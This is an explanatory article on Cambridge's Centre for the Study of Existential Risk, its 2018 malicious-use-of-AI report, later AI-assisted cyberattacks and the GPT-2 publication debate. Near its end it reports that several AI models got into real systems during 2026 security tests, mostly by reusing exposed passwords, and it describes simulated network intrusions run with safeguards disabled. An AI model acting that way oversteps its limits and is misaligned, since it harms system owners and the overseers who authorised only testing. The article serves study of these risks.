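# The Managing Extreme Technological Risks programme at Cambridge and its early work on AI safety

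## The programme, the idea of extreme technological risk, and the Leverhulme Centre

Managing Extreme Technological Risks was the first large research programme of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge centre that studies threats of human extinction and civilisational collapse. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded it from October 2015. The programme covered subjects from engineered viruses to the loss of species, and artificial intelligence (AI) was only one part. The AI work is of interest mainly because CSER's researchers did it when, by their own account, no existing system was capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They were already asking who might misuse AI systems and whether developers should publish everything they build. The best-known result is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report with authors from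 many institutions. Identifying the programme's own contribution takes some care, because CSER's staff did much of their AI work with other partners and funders.

CSER grew out of a chance meeting in 2011, when the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden 2015). Tallinn was spending much of his time trying to persuade people that AI put humanity at risk. He told Price that, when he felt pessimistic, he considered an accident with AI a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer. Price repeated the remark when the University of Cambridge announced the proposed centre. Price introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, whose book *Our Final Century* (2003) had dealt with catastrophic risk, and the three founded CSER in 2012. AI had brought Price and Tallinn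 together, but Rees's influence widened the agenda to include synthetic biology, climate change and geoengineering, and the programme kept that breadth.

For three years the centre consisted of a website, an advisory board and a series of meetings. Price told Hebden that the founders had picked eminent board members, including Stephen Hawking, to counter "any perception of flakiness". The first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, according to CSER's *About us*, a month before the Templeton grant began. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* lists the grant as number 0128, for $2,744,668 from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018, with Price as director.

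### What makes a risk extreme and technological

The grant text begins with familiar dangers, both natural ones such as asteroid impacts and the decades-old, human-made threat of nuclear war. It then turns to new developments, such as AI and biotechnology, that "may soon pose more direct catastrophic threats". An extreme technological risk, in this sense, is a possible catastrophe, up to human extinction, arising from new technology.

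In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, based the case for setting asteroids aside on how rarely natural catastrophes happen. The impact that killed the dinosaurs happened 65 million years ago, and by his account the last volcanic eruption that came close to wiping out humanity happened about 70,000 years ago. Taken at face value, one near miss in 70,000 years is a chance of roughly one in 700 per century. Human power over the planet, by contrast, is growing all the time. There is no such record for technologies that nobody has built yet, and according to the grant text, the level of these risks was hard to assess because they had received little serious scientific attention. The missing record is a good reason to study the risks, but it is not evidence that they are high.

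Nuclear war is hard to place in this scheme. It is plainly technological, and the grant text separates it from the newer threats mostly by age. CSER did not make this distinction on its own page for the programme, where it listed nuclear war, climate change and ecological collapse among its concerns alongside engineered pandemics and advanced AI. In practice, the programme used a broader idea of extreme technological risk than the one its funder published.

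Ó hÉigeartaigh defined existential risk for the foundation as a threat that might wipe out humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its potential to flourish. This definition covers any cause, whereas extreme technological risk is limited to technological causes but includes less severe outcomes. An asteroid that ended the species would be an existential catastrophe but not a technological one. An engineered virus that killed several hundred million people would fall under extreme technological risk, but it would not be existential if civilisation recovered. CSER's argument for urgency relies on the interests of future generations, who have no voice in present politics and would lose everything if civilisation ended, so it has far less force for a disaster from which people recover.

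The main worries in the grant text are that new technology might put the power to do catastrophic harm in "dangerously few human hands" and that AI might take that power out of human hands altogether.

The worry about technology in few hands is about who has access to it and what they want. Building a nuclear arsenal takes a state, but a small group with modest equipment might one day be able to build a dangerous pathogen. By contrast, humans could lose control of AI even if nobody intended harm. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that a system creative enough to reach a difficult goal may do so in a way its designers never foresaw, with harmful side effects, even if the goal is good. He credited the point to Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who advised the programme and wrote *Superintelligence*. Price had made a similar point about gorillas, which are dying out because humans arrange the environment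 to suit themselves, not because humans wish them harm.

A remedy for one worry may do nothing for the other. Restricting access could keep a dangerous tool from a terrorist, but it would not help if careful owners had given a powerful system the wrong goal. The 2018 report is about misuse by a small number of people. It may have focused on misuse partly because that seemed the nearer problem. Ó hÉigeartaigh reported that hardly any expert he had spoken to thought AI with general, human-like abilities was less than 20 years away, and that some thought it was centuries away.

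### From a preliminary model to a classification

To "manage" such risks, the researchers would begin with a preliminary model of the components needed to study and handle them, put some of it into practice, and revise the model based on what worked and what failed. Price told Hebden that CSER's overall goal was to write a manual, "metaphorically speaking", for this class of risk. CSER's working hypothesis was that people from different disciplines, in one centre with strong links to technologists and policymakers, would find insights and approaches that had been missing. That seems sensible but is hard to check, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that was prevented and the programme had no comparison group. The programme's publications show that AI was a small part of its work. Of eight that the foundation displays with the grant, one is openly about AI, and the others cover topics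 such as bioengineering, patents, historical explanation and ways of quantifying existential hazards.

*Classifying global catastrophic risks*, published by Avin, Wintle and colleagues in 2018, is the most systematic product of this effort. They thank the Templeton World Charity Foundation for its support, so the paper clearly belongs to the programme. Earlier research had mostly traced a single causal path from an event to mass death. Avin and colleagues instead broke scenarios down along three dimensions so that specialists could compare the parts.

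One dimension is the critical system that breaks down, which the paper defines as any system or process whose disturbance beyond a certain limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. The seven groups of critical systems are physical systems, biogeochemical systems, cells, anatomy, whole organisms, ecological systems, and "sociotechnological" systems such as food supply and health care. Because a local breakdown is not a global catastrophe, the second dimension is how the damage spreads: through global natural processes, such as winds that carry dust; through human networks, such as air travel or the internet; or through replicators, which copy themselves, such as viruses or computer worms. The third dimension is the failure to prevent or contain the damage, which may lie with individuals, in relations between people, in institutions or beyond any single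 institution. In the paper's example, humanity cannot deflect an asteroid, the impact throws up dust that spreads around the world, and the dust blocks sunlight for long enough to ruin the food supply.

Weaponised AI is one of the eight scenarios in the paper's main table. The paper does not narrate this scenario, but most of the following example comes from its remarks on cyber attacks. An attacker could use an AI system to find flaws in software shared by power stations and hospitals, then write a worm to exploit them. The critical systems at risk are sociotechnological: health care, security, electricity, and the mines that provide raw materials. The attack would spread at the speed of digital communication, and the worm would extend its reach by replicating. A long loss of water and power, or the social unrest that followed, could hurt more people than the original disruption.

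Prevention can fail in several ways at once. An engineer puts off a software update. A company sees no profit in better security. A regulator has the job of promoting the industry it supervises, a fault that Avin and colleagues identify in Japan's nuclear oversight before the Fukushima accident. States have no good way to monitor one another. Each of these failures points to a different remedy and a different profession that should be involved.

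The classification is useful when different causes do damage in the same way. Asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars could all reduce the sunlight that reaches the ground, so a method of producing food without sunlight would help against all of them. Among the paper's six protective strategies, the closest equivalent for AI is digital resilience, which would limit the damage whether a system failed through malice or error.

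The scheme does not measure how likely any scenario is. Classifying the worm does not show that anyone could build it or that defenders would fail to stop it, and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it hard to tell at the time whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that a measure that bears on many risks does not automatically deserve priority, because probability, cost and effectiveness also matter, and that even searching every combination would not rule out surprises. They picked the eight scenarios partly because they were familiar and plausible, so a crowded cell in the table partly reflects their selection. They also left failures of prevention out of the table, because that dimension splits each scenario into many. As a result, a pandemic that escapes from a laboratory and one missed by poor veterinary surveillance look the same in the table, though they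 call for quite different policies.

The scheme also suits one of the programme's two worries, weaponised AI, better than the other, AI outside human control. With a weapon, an analyst can ask what it attacks and how the damage spreads. An AI system outside human control might change its route whenever people blocked one, which is hard to capture in a fixed table. The paper mentions accidents with advanced AI in its introduction, but the only AI entry among the eight scenarios is weaponised AI. The scheme has lasted nonetheless, and the note at the head of the reprint by Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2024) describes the paper as a framework for much of CSER's research.

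### The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence

Two months into the programme, its director, Price, also became head of a larger project, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). In December 2015 the University of Cambridge (2015) announced a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust for the new AI research centre. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) reported in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that the money, just over $15 million, would last ten years. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor of information engineering, led the centre with Price. Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley headed the partner sites. The centre formally launched on 19 October 2016, according to the University of Cambridge (2016).

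According to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015), CSER's staff developed the proposal for CFI with CRASSH, Cambridge's humanities and social sciences research centre, and CFI would stand alone while collaborating extensively with CSER. CFI's remit was narrower than CSER's in that it covered only AI, but wider in that it included AI's benefits as well as its dangers, the short term as well as the long, and questions such as what kinds of intelligence there are and how to treat autonomous weapons.

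Spread evenly, the Leverhulme grant came to about $1.5 million a year for AI alone, compared with about $915,000 a year from Templeton for everything the programme covered. The same people often worked for both the programme and the Leverhulme Centre. CSER told its management board that a joint team from the two centres led the discussions on trust in AI at a United Nations summit in May 2018. A Cambridge affiliation and a familiar author are therefore weak evidence that the programme paid for a piece of AI research. An acknowledgement in the paper is much better evidence.

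Setting up CFI also took up a considerable share of CSER's leadership time in 2016 and 2017, especially Ó hÉigeartaigh's. Most of CSER's postdoctoral researchers arrived only in mid-2016 and finished their first papers during 2017, so the three-year grant supported perhaps two years of research at full strength. Outsiders who judged CSER by its early output were judging it while it was still hiring.

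Ó hÉigeartaigh connected the two enterprises. He has a doctorate in genomics and had run research programmes at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He then secured CSER's funding, recruited its team and became principal investigator on its research projects, according to CRASSH. He is now an associate director and programme director at CFI, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. Shahar Avin, the first author of the classification, was a CSER researcher with a Cambridge doctorate on how to allocate public money to science, and had worked for some years as a software engineer. According to CSER, he was interested in putting safeguards into practice where the parties have conflicting incentives. He became joint lead author of the 2018 report. He is now an assistant research professor at CSER, according to the Institute for Technology and Humanity's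 *Shahar Avin*.

### When the programme ended

The grant closed on 30 September 2018, but the programme continued. Late that year CSER announced that Luke Kemp, a specialist in international relations and climate policy, was joining its strand on horizon scanning, the organised search for early signs of new threats and opportunities. Kemp led a workshop on biological engineering in October 2019, and in early 2020 CSER still listed Managing Extreme Technological Risks as one of its four research areas. It is unclear whether an extension of the grant or some other fund paid for this later work. About 2019 is a fair end date for the programme era, though not for the grant.

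In December 2019 the foundation began a successor grant of $1,606,435 under Rees. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* calls the earlier programme a pilot and lists malicious use of AI among its examples of global risk. CSER is now one of three research centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside CFI, according to the institute's *Our Research*. CSER also contributes to a master's degree in global risk and resilience, for which the University of Cambridge advertised for a new teacher in 2026 in *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience*.

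## Malicious use of AI: the 2017 workshop and the 2018 report

CSER's best-known work on AI began at a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Avin chaired it with Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed. The institute organised the event jointly with CSER and CFI. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) lists 36 participants. Most worked at universities, but staff from OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft also attended. CSER's notice of the event also mentions experts in counter-terrorism and law enforcement. It gives the topics as automated hacking, targeted propaganda, autonomous weapons, and the ownership and regulation of advanced AI. The 2018 report left out ownership, treating corporate and state control of the technology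 as outside its scope.

The first day opened with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics that focused on neglected risks. In the afternoon, small groups discussed how attackers might use AI and then how to stop them. Some participants returned the next day, agreed that the field needed a research agenda, and voted on which protective measures seemed useful and workable. The sessions ran under the Chatham House Rule, which let participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so outsiders cannot tell which ideas came from CSER.

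Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who had attended the workshop. The published report lists 26 authors in order of contribution. Brundage is first and Avin second, and they are joint corresponding authors. Ó hÉigeartaigh is sixteenth, followed by Simon Beard and Haydn Belfield, also of CSER. Four authors are from CSER, seven from the Future of Humanity Institute and three from OpenAI. Sixteen of the 26 had attended the workshop.

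The acknowledgements mention partial support from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that funds work on catastrophic risks, but not the Templeton grant. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence also lists the report among its papers. CSER can fairly claim credit for a large share of the work through Avin, but there is no good evidence that the programme paid for it.

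### What counts as malicious use

Brundage and colleagues offer what they acknowledge is a loose definition of malicious use: all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society". To count, a case must involve someone using AI against another party or subverting an AI system that the other party relies on. If a self-driving car crashes because its software failed to read a stop sign correctly, the crash is an accident and a matter for AI safety, but if someone altered the sign so that the car would misread it, the crash is malicious use.

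The same test rules out bias. A lending system that marks down applicants from one district because of skewed training data does them real harm, but nobody intended it. The report also excludes damage that results from the combined actions of parties who mean no harm, such as mass unemployment or a race in which rival developers skimp on safety. It describes these threats as urgent but leaves them to others.

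Intent is harder to establish when the attacker is a government. The 2018 report defines harm from the victim's point of view, so it can count a state's surveillance of dissidents as malicious even if officials see it as keeping order. It acknowledges that the same tools can catch terrorists. Its definition can therefore classify uses as good or bad, but not the tools themselves.

The report covers only technology that already existed in 2018, at least as a research demonstration, or that was plausible within five years, by early 2023. In the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, however, Ó hÉigeartaigh described the report as looking five to ten years ahead. Several of its forecasts appear to have come true after the five-year limit but within ten years.

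### From six properties to three changes

The argument starts from six properties of AI. It is dual use. A program that searches software for flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, and a drone that delivers parcels need not differ much from one that delivers explosives. AI systems are often efficient and scalable: a trained system does a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and more computing power or more copies get more of the task done. They can exceed human ability. They can make an attacker more anonymous and put more psychological distance between attacker and victim. New methods spread quickly, because other researchers often reproduce an algorithm within days or weeks. AI systems also have unsolved weaknesses. For example, an attacker can corrupt a system's training data or craft an input that the system misreads but a person would not.

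From these properties Brundage and colleagues derive three changes, all on the condition that nobody develops adequate defences.

Existing threats expand if AI makes tasks that used to need skilled labour cheap. More people can then afford an attack, repeat it more often, and aim it at victims who were not worth the trouble before. Anonymity and distance may also make people more willing to attack. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* points out that even military drone operators, who must still watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress. An attacker who hands the whole task to a machine might feel much less distress.

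AI makes possible some attacks that were previously beyond anyone's ability, such as imitating a stranger's voice convincingly or choosing a flight path for every drone in a swarm. Other new threats arise because the defender has adopted AI. If one system controls many robots, deceiving it once could make them all fail together.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also predicted that typical attacks would become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace, and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

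They describe these changes in digital, physical and political security, using short fictional scenes that they present as illustrations, not forecasts. In the digital scene, large companies first use machine learning to find flaws in their own software. A year or two later, criminals adopt the same methods and infect hundreds of millions of devices. Tens of millions of people pay a €300 ransom, and the countermeasures that stop the outbreak disable millions more machines. In the physical scene, a cleaning robot of a common make joins a ministry's own robots, recognises the finance minister and explodes. The buyer had paid cash, and the investigators have no further leads.

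In the political scene, a police officer arrests a man because a predictive system has flagged him for posting angry messages about corruption and ordering materials for a protest. No criminal or faulty machine is involved. The officer cites the system's 99.9% accuracy. The scene doesn't work out what this implies, but if it means one false alarm per thousand innocent people, the system would wrongly flag about 50,000 people in a country of 50 million.

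The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it covers only the direction of changes, not their size. It also considers only how some properties help attackers. Analysis that takes little effort, for example, helps an attacker hide but also helps an investigator trace the attack. The report covers this later, in its discussion of defence.

### The arithmetic of spear phishing

Spear phishing, a recurring example in the report, shows how large the effect could be. Ordinary phishing sends everyone the same fraudulent message, while spear phishing tailors the message to one person, often by posing as a friend or colleague. Tailoring works better but takes skilled research, so attackers have had to choose between sending a generic message to many people and a more convincing one to a few.

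An attack is worthwhile when the gain from success exceeds the cost of the attack divided by its chance of success. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that researching and writing to one person costs a fraudster $200 in labour, and one message in ten succeeds. The gain must then exceed $200 ÷ 0.1, or $2,000. If 1,000 people in a population of a million could lose that much, the fraudster writes to those 1,000, spends $200,000 and catches 100. The fraudster would also catch 100 people by sending the whole million a generic message that cost a tenth of a cent per person and fooled one in 10,000.

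Now suppose software cuts the cost of a tailored message to $1 and the success rate stays the same. The smallest gain worth pursuing falls to $10. If 600,000 of the million people could lose that much, it becomes worth sending each of them a tailored message, and the expected number of victims rises from 100 to 60,000.

The software would not have to write as well as the fraudster. At $1 a message, the success rate could fall from one in ten to one in 2,000 before the threshold climbed back to $2,000. A mediocre system could therefore matter a good deal, and the argument did not depend on assuming human-level AI.

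The calculation leaves out the work that comes after a victim replies, such as keeping up the deception and collecting the money, although Brundage and colleagues expected criminals to automate some of that too. It also keeps the success rate constant, but in practice better filters and warier recipients would lower it as the number of messages grew.

In 2018 the evidence for this shift was suggestive. Researchers at ZeroFox, a security company, had built a fully automatic system that wrote tailored messages on Twitter and got a high rate of clicks. This showed that such attacks were possible, but the researchers were working on the defenders' side. Russian hackers had sent tailored messages to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department, which showed that attackers wanted to tailor messages at scale, but nobody had established that they used AI.

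### The balance between attack and defence

Brundage and colleagues analyse whether attackers or defenders would gain more in the long run, but leave the question open. Much depends on how easily attackers can obtain new methods, which is why the report's proposals on publication became its most disputed part. Scalability helps defenders as well as attackers, and their standard example is spam filters. A company can use data from all its users to improve a single filter that protects them all at once.

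Such protection is unevenly distributed. Governments and large corporations can pay for the best defences, so the authors concluded that the most devastating attacks were also the least likely. Small firms, poor states and individuals depend on the protection built into the products they use. Often the person who suffers from a breach cannot prevent it, because a company holds the data and decides how much to spend on security. Reliance on a few large platforms also concentrates data and power, and makes the failure of any one platform more damaging.

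*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was most pessimistic about near-term physical security. An airport can install radar and nets against drones, but a city cannot do the same for every street, and a defence is uneconomic if it costs much more than the drone it stops. No single company can protect the streets as Google protects inboxes. But hardware was easier to govern than software. DJI alone held about 70% of the consumer drone market, so rules for a few companies might have reduced the risk considerably.

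*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also predicts that people will be harder to protect from manipulation than computers from intrusion. It notes that even cybersecurity experts fall for well-made spear phishing. Software makers can send a fix to every copy of a program, but there is no equivalent for human credulity. There is a partial counterexample, however. According to the report's own footnotes, France's election rules kept Emmanuel Macron's opponent from exploiting emails hacked from his campaign in 2017, and the leak mattered much less than the one from Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016. So institutions can limit the damage from manipulation even if individuals remain easy to fool.

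Overall, the 26 authors thought defences would probably win where the solution was visible, needed little new coordination and suited existing incentives. Elsewhere they feared a steady run of small and medium-sized attacks that would wear away trust. They still disagreed about much of this when they published.

### The forecasts, nearly nine years on

In February 2018 Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They added that such an attack might be hard to recognise, since a phishing campaign looks much the same whether AI, simple automation or a person wrote the messages. In a survey at the Black Hat security conference, 62% of respondents expected attackers to use AI within a year. The technology was still weak. In 2016 the US military research agency DARPA ran a contest for programs that attack and defend without human help, and the winner did poorly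 when it later faced human experts.

Well-documented cases came years later. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. A year later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. Artex, the software most prominent in them, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission.

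The NCSC's description closely matches the forecast that existing threats would expand. AI was making attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. They were running software designed for testing defences on cheap and capable open models, a clear example of dual use and rapid diffusion. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) makes the same judgement more generally, that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want and highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

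This forecast held, although the clearest evidence for it dates from after the five-year window closed. Some attackers may well have used AI earlier without anyone noticing, so the change itself is harder to date than the evidence.

Automated hacking also arrived after the same deadline. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, in April 2026. The institute then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way to break in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

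The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing. As with tailored messages, the price matters because a great many networks are worth attacking at $50 an attempt.

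It is less clear how far the ability extends to the best-defended systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI had concluded from preliminary tests that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra, a level that includes planning and carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Range results are evidence about capability, not malicious use, because no one in the test meant any harm.

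Some of the most striking incidents of 2026 also fall outside the 2018 definition, because nobody intended them. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that several models built by OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic got into real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by simple methods such as reusing exposed passwords. These incidents belong with the programme's other concern, AI outside human control.

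The 2018 report also predicted that AI would speed up the discovery of software flaws, and it has. In early November 2026, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Large software makers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in October. Attackers may never exploit most of these flaws, but if they exploited even a small, constant share, doubling the number found would double the number exploited.

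British officials saw no matching surge in attacks at first. Martin reported that when Horne gave his warning, experts had yet to see attackers exploiting more flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Some of those attackers may simply have switched to AI tools, in which case the total number of attacks would have risen by less.

The balance between attack and defence therefore remains about as open as it was in the 2018 report. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September 2026 that AI favours attackers, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. The record pace of repairs is evidence against his view, at least for organisations that install them. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that the risk calculus had changed for every organisation.

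It is too early to say whether people have proved harder to protect than computers. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* warned of convincing forgeries, but this partly described the present, since fake videos made with face-swapping software were already spreading online in late 2017, while the report was being written. The report also said it was unclear how far automated accounts swayed public opinion. That effect is still hard to measure, because a voter may change sides for many reasons, whereas software flaws are recorded in public registers. Even with a good measure of persuasion, the comparison would also require evidence that computers had become safer, and the events of 2026 hardly suggest that.

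Physical attacks are the hardest to judge. The Islamic State and Hamas were already using human-piloted drones in 2018, so later drone attacks do not by themselves confirm anything about AI. An attack would be a real test if autonomy let one person do the work of many, or if software picked out the victim. Cyberattacks on power or water systems could also do physical harm, but AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure are still a forecast. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts them within two years.

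## Openness in AI research: the report's proposals and the dispute over them

In 2018, researchers posted most new AI work online, often with the source code, so anyone, including attackers, could usually get the latest methods for free. Brundage and colleagues raised the disputed question of whether the field should keep publishing everything by default.

The report's four formal recommendations are much milder. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers and avoid impeding research unless the benefits justify doing so. Researchers should take the dual use of their work seriously, let it influence what they work on, and alert the right people when they can foresee harm. The field should adopt good practices from disciplines with more experience of dual use, such as computer security. More kinds of people should join the discussion, from ethicists to national security experts.

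These are all hard to object to. Openness comes up one level down, as one of four areas the authors proposed for further research. The others were lessons from cybersecurity, a culture of responsibility among researchers, and technical and legal measures such as monitoring computing hardware. When the report was published, the authors wanted to start a discussion and did not propose a specific solution.

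### Ways to share less than everything

A research group can be open to different degrees. It can announce a result, outline the method, release the source code, or provide a trained model with a tutorial. Each step reduces the skill and computing power others need to reproduce the result, so stopping short of the last step makes copying harder for everyone, including attackers.

Under pre-publication risk assessment, researchers would ask what might happen if a capability became widely available, then decide how much to release. Brundage and colleagues suggested starting with sensitive areas such as digital security, though they wondered whether even that was premature. Their example was software that imitates a particular person's voice, which the company Lyrebird was about to offer as a service. Fraudsters would want it, but so would security testers checking whether an organisation's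 staff would fall for a fake call.

Under central access, customers send requests to a provider's computers and get results back, but never receive the underlying code. The provider can ban malicious use in its terms and limit how fast anyone uses the system. An attacker who can send only a few spear phishing messages an hour, for example, loses the advantage of automation. The 2018 report acknowledges that an attacker might reconstruct the model by sending it enough queries, that well-meaning researchers could not study its workings, and that the provider or a dishonest employee could misuse it.

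The authors also suggested sharing the most hazardous work, such as tools for automated hacking, only within a trusted group. Members would need good security and might have to accept random inspections. Companies already exchange information about cyber attacks in a similar way. The members would publish the work if they concluded that wider release would do no harm.

### Lessons from computer security and biology

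Two ideas borrowed from computer security were fairly uncontroversial. Brundage and colleagues wanted AI developers to make extensive use of red teaming, in which experts attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses before an enemy does. They also asked whether researchers should disclose flaws in AI systems, such as inputs that make an image classifier fail, confidentially at first. In computer security, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker first and publishes once the maker has had time to fix it.

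They also cited confidential disclosure as a precedent for delaying the publication of AI research in general, which is a much bigger step. The maker of flawed software can repair it, after which secrecy is no longer needed, but if the danger is that a program writes convincing lies, there is no one to notify and no obvious repair.

The report treated biology's debate over gain-of-function research, in which scientists make organisms more dangerous to understand a threat, as a good model of how a field should argue about disclosure. It also praised the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists promoted a pause in some genetic engineering experiments and started work on containing the risks. But biologists restrict very few papers, so restriction does little harm to their science. The report acknowledged that AI would need new institutions if restriction became common.

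The report used cryptography as a cautionary example. Like AI, cryptography consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers and can protect people as well as harm them. Governments had so much difficulty controlling its export that the report argued AI policy should avoid similar controls or pursue them very cautiously.

### The argument for restraint

The case for publishing less has four premises: AI is dual use, open release spreads capability quickly, some delay or restriction reduces harm, and this benefit outweighs the loss to science.

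Hardly anyone disputes that AI is dual use, but that does little to show which research to withhold. Brundage and colleagues compared AI to human intelligence, which is also dual use, and conceded that researchers may be unable to avoid work that someone could use to cause harm. Deciding whether to withhold a particular paper requires an estimate of its risk. According to Futurism's *Making AI More Secret Could Prevent Us From Making It Better*, the analyst Jon Collins complained that the report included little about how likely its scenarios were. His complaint is fair, since the report gives no probabilities for them.

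The rapid spread of AI is a reason for caution, but it also makes restrictions less effective. If competent outsiders can rebuild an algorithm within weeks, withholding the code delays its spread only briefly. Futurism objected that restriction would not stop malicious people from getting AI and might hinder those using it for good. The 2018 report concedes much of this. It predicts that limits on code alone would not fully succeed, because some researchers would not comply and well-funded attackers could steal what they wanted. Its claim is more modest than the one Futurism attacked, expressing the hope that such limits, combined with better security and greater awareness, would reduce the risk from less capable attackers.

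Whether restricting publication reduces harm depends on whether attackers or defenders make better use of published work. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) considers this question separately from the wider benefits of open science, and records the view that publishing raises awareness of risks and supports people working on defences. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* goes further and says that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. Each position is plausible in some cases. Whether publishing a flaw helps defenders or attackers, for example, depends on how quickly defenders can fix it. This favours assessing each capability separately over adopting a general rule about openness.

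The claim that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks is the weakest part of the argument, because the report leaves out a large drawback, which is that central access gives power to whoever runs the service. Some people at the 2017 workshop considered concentration of power the biggest threat from AI. The report did warn that companies might use misuse as an excuse for commercial secrecy, and it asked anyone who restricted research to give public reasons. Public reasons make an excuse easier to spot, but they don't reduce the concentration of power.

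People with different beliefs can also support the same policy. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019), Jess Whittlestone, who worked at CFI, and Ovadya separated disagreements about how much harm misuse or secrecy would do from disagreements about whether restriction works and whether more dangerous systems are coming. On their analysis, someone could think a system harmless and still want its developers to practise restraint because more dangerous systems may follow.

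### GPT-2 as a test

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, announced GPT-2, a program trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write coherent paragraphs on many subjects, though it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI published a technical paper and a small version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. The company called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

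In May, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release. The version released in February had 124 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns from data. OpenAI then released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November, nine months after the announcement. In the meantime, it shared the larger models with selected research partners, much as the 2018 report had suggested for trusted groups.

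Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and research director at Nvidia, criticised the decision, saying the risks were still very far away, according to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019). Sam Bowman of New York University, who had commented on a draft of the announcement, told Axios that the decision felt like a "worst-of-both-worlds compromise" that slowed research without making anyone safer in the long term. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make.

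Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, gave the most useful estimate of what the delay could achieve. GPT-2 was about ten times the size of its predecessor, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, Howard (2019) therefore assumed that training it would take 80 processors a month, at a rental cost of about $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with trial and error. An organisation willing to wait ten months could buy eight processors and train the model for around $20,000.

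At those prices, secrecy would shut out small organisations but not a foreign government, which Howard thought was the most likely source of serious disinformation. He still saw value in a couple of months' warning, and ended by saying he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

One critic, the American digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), had co-released the 2018 report, and its employee Peter Eckersley was a co-author. EFF's statement on the release focused on the danger of running important AI systems on insecure computers and expressed no reservation about the proposals on openness. A year later, EFF criticised OpenAI for giving journalists access to the full model while refusing it to academics, and for publishing a list of dangers without a rigorous assessment. It feared that other large laboratories would take the decision as permission to publish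 less.

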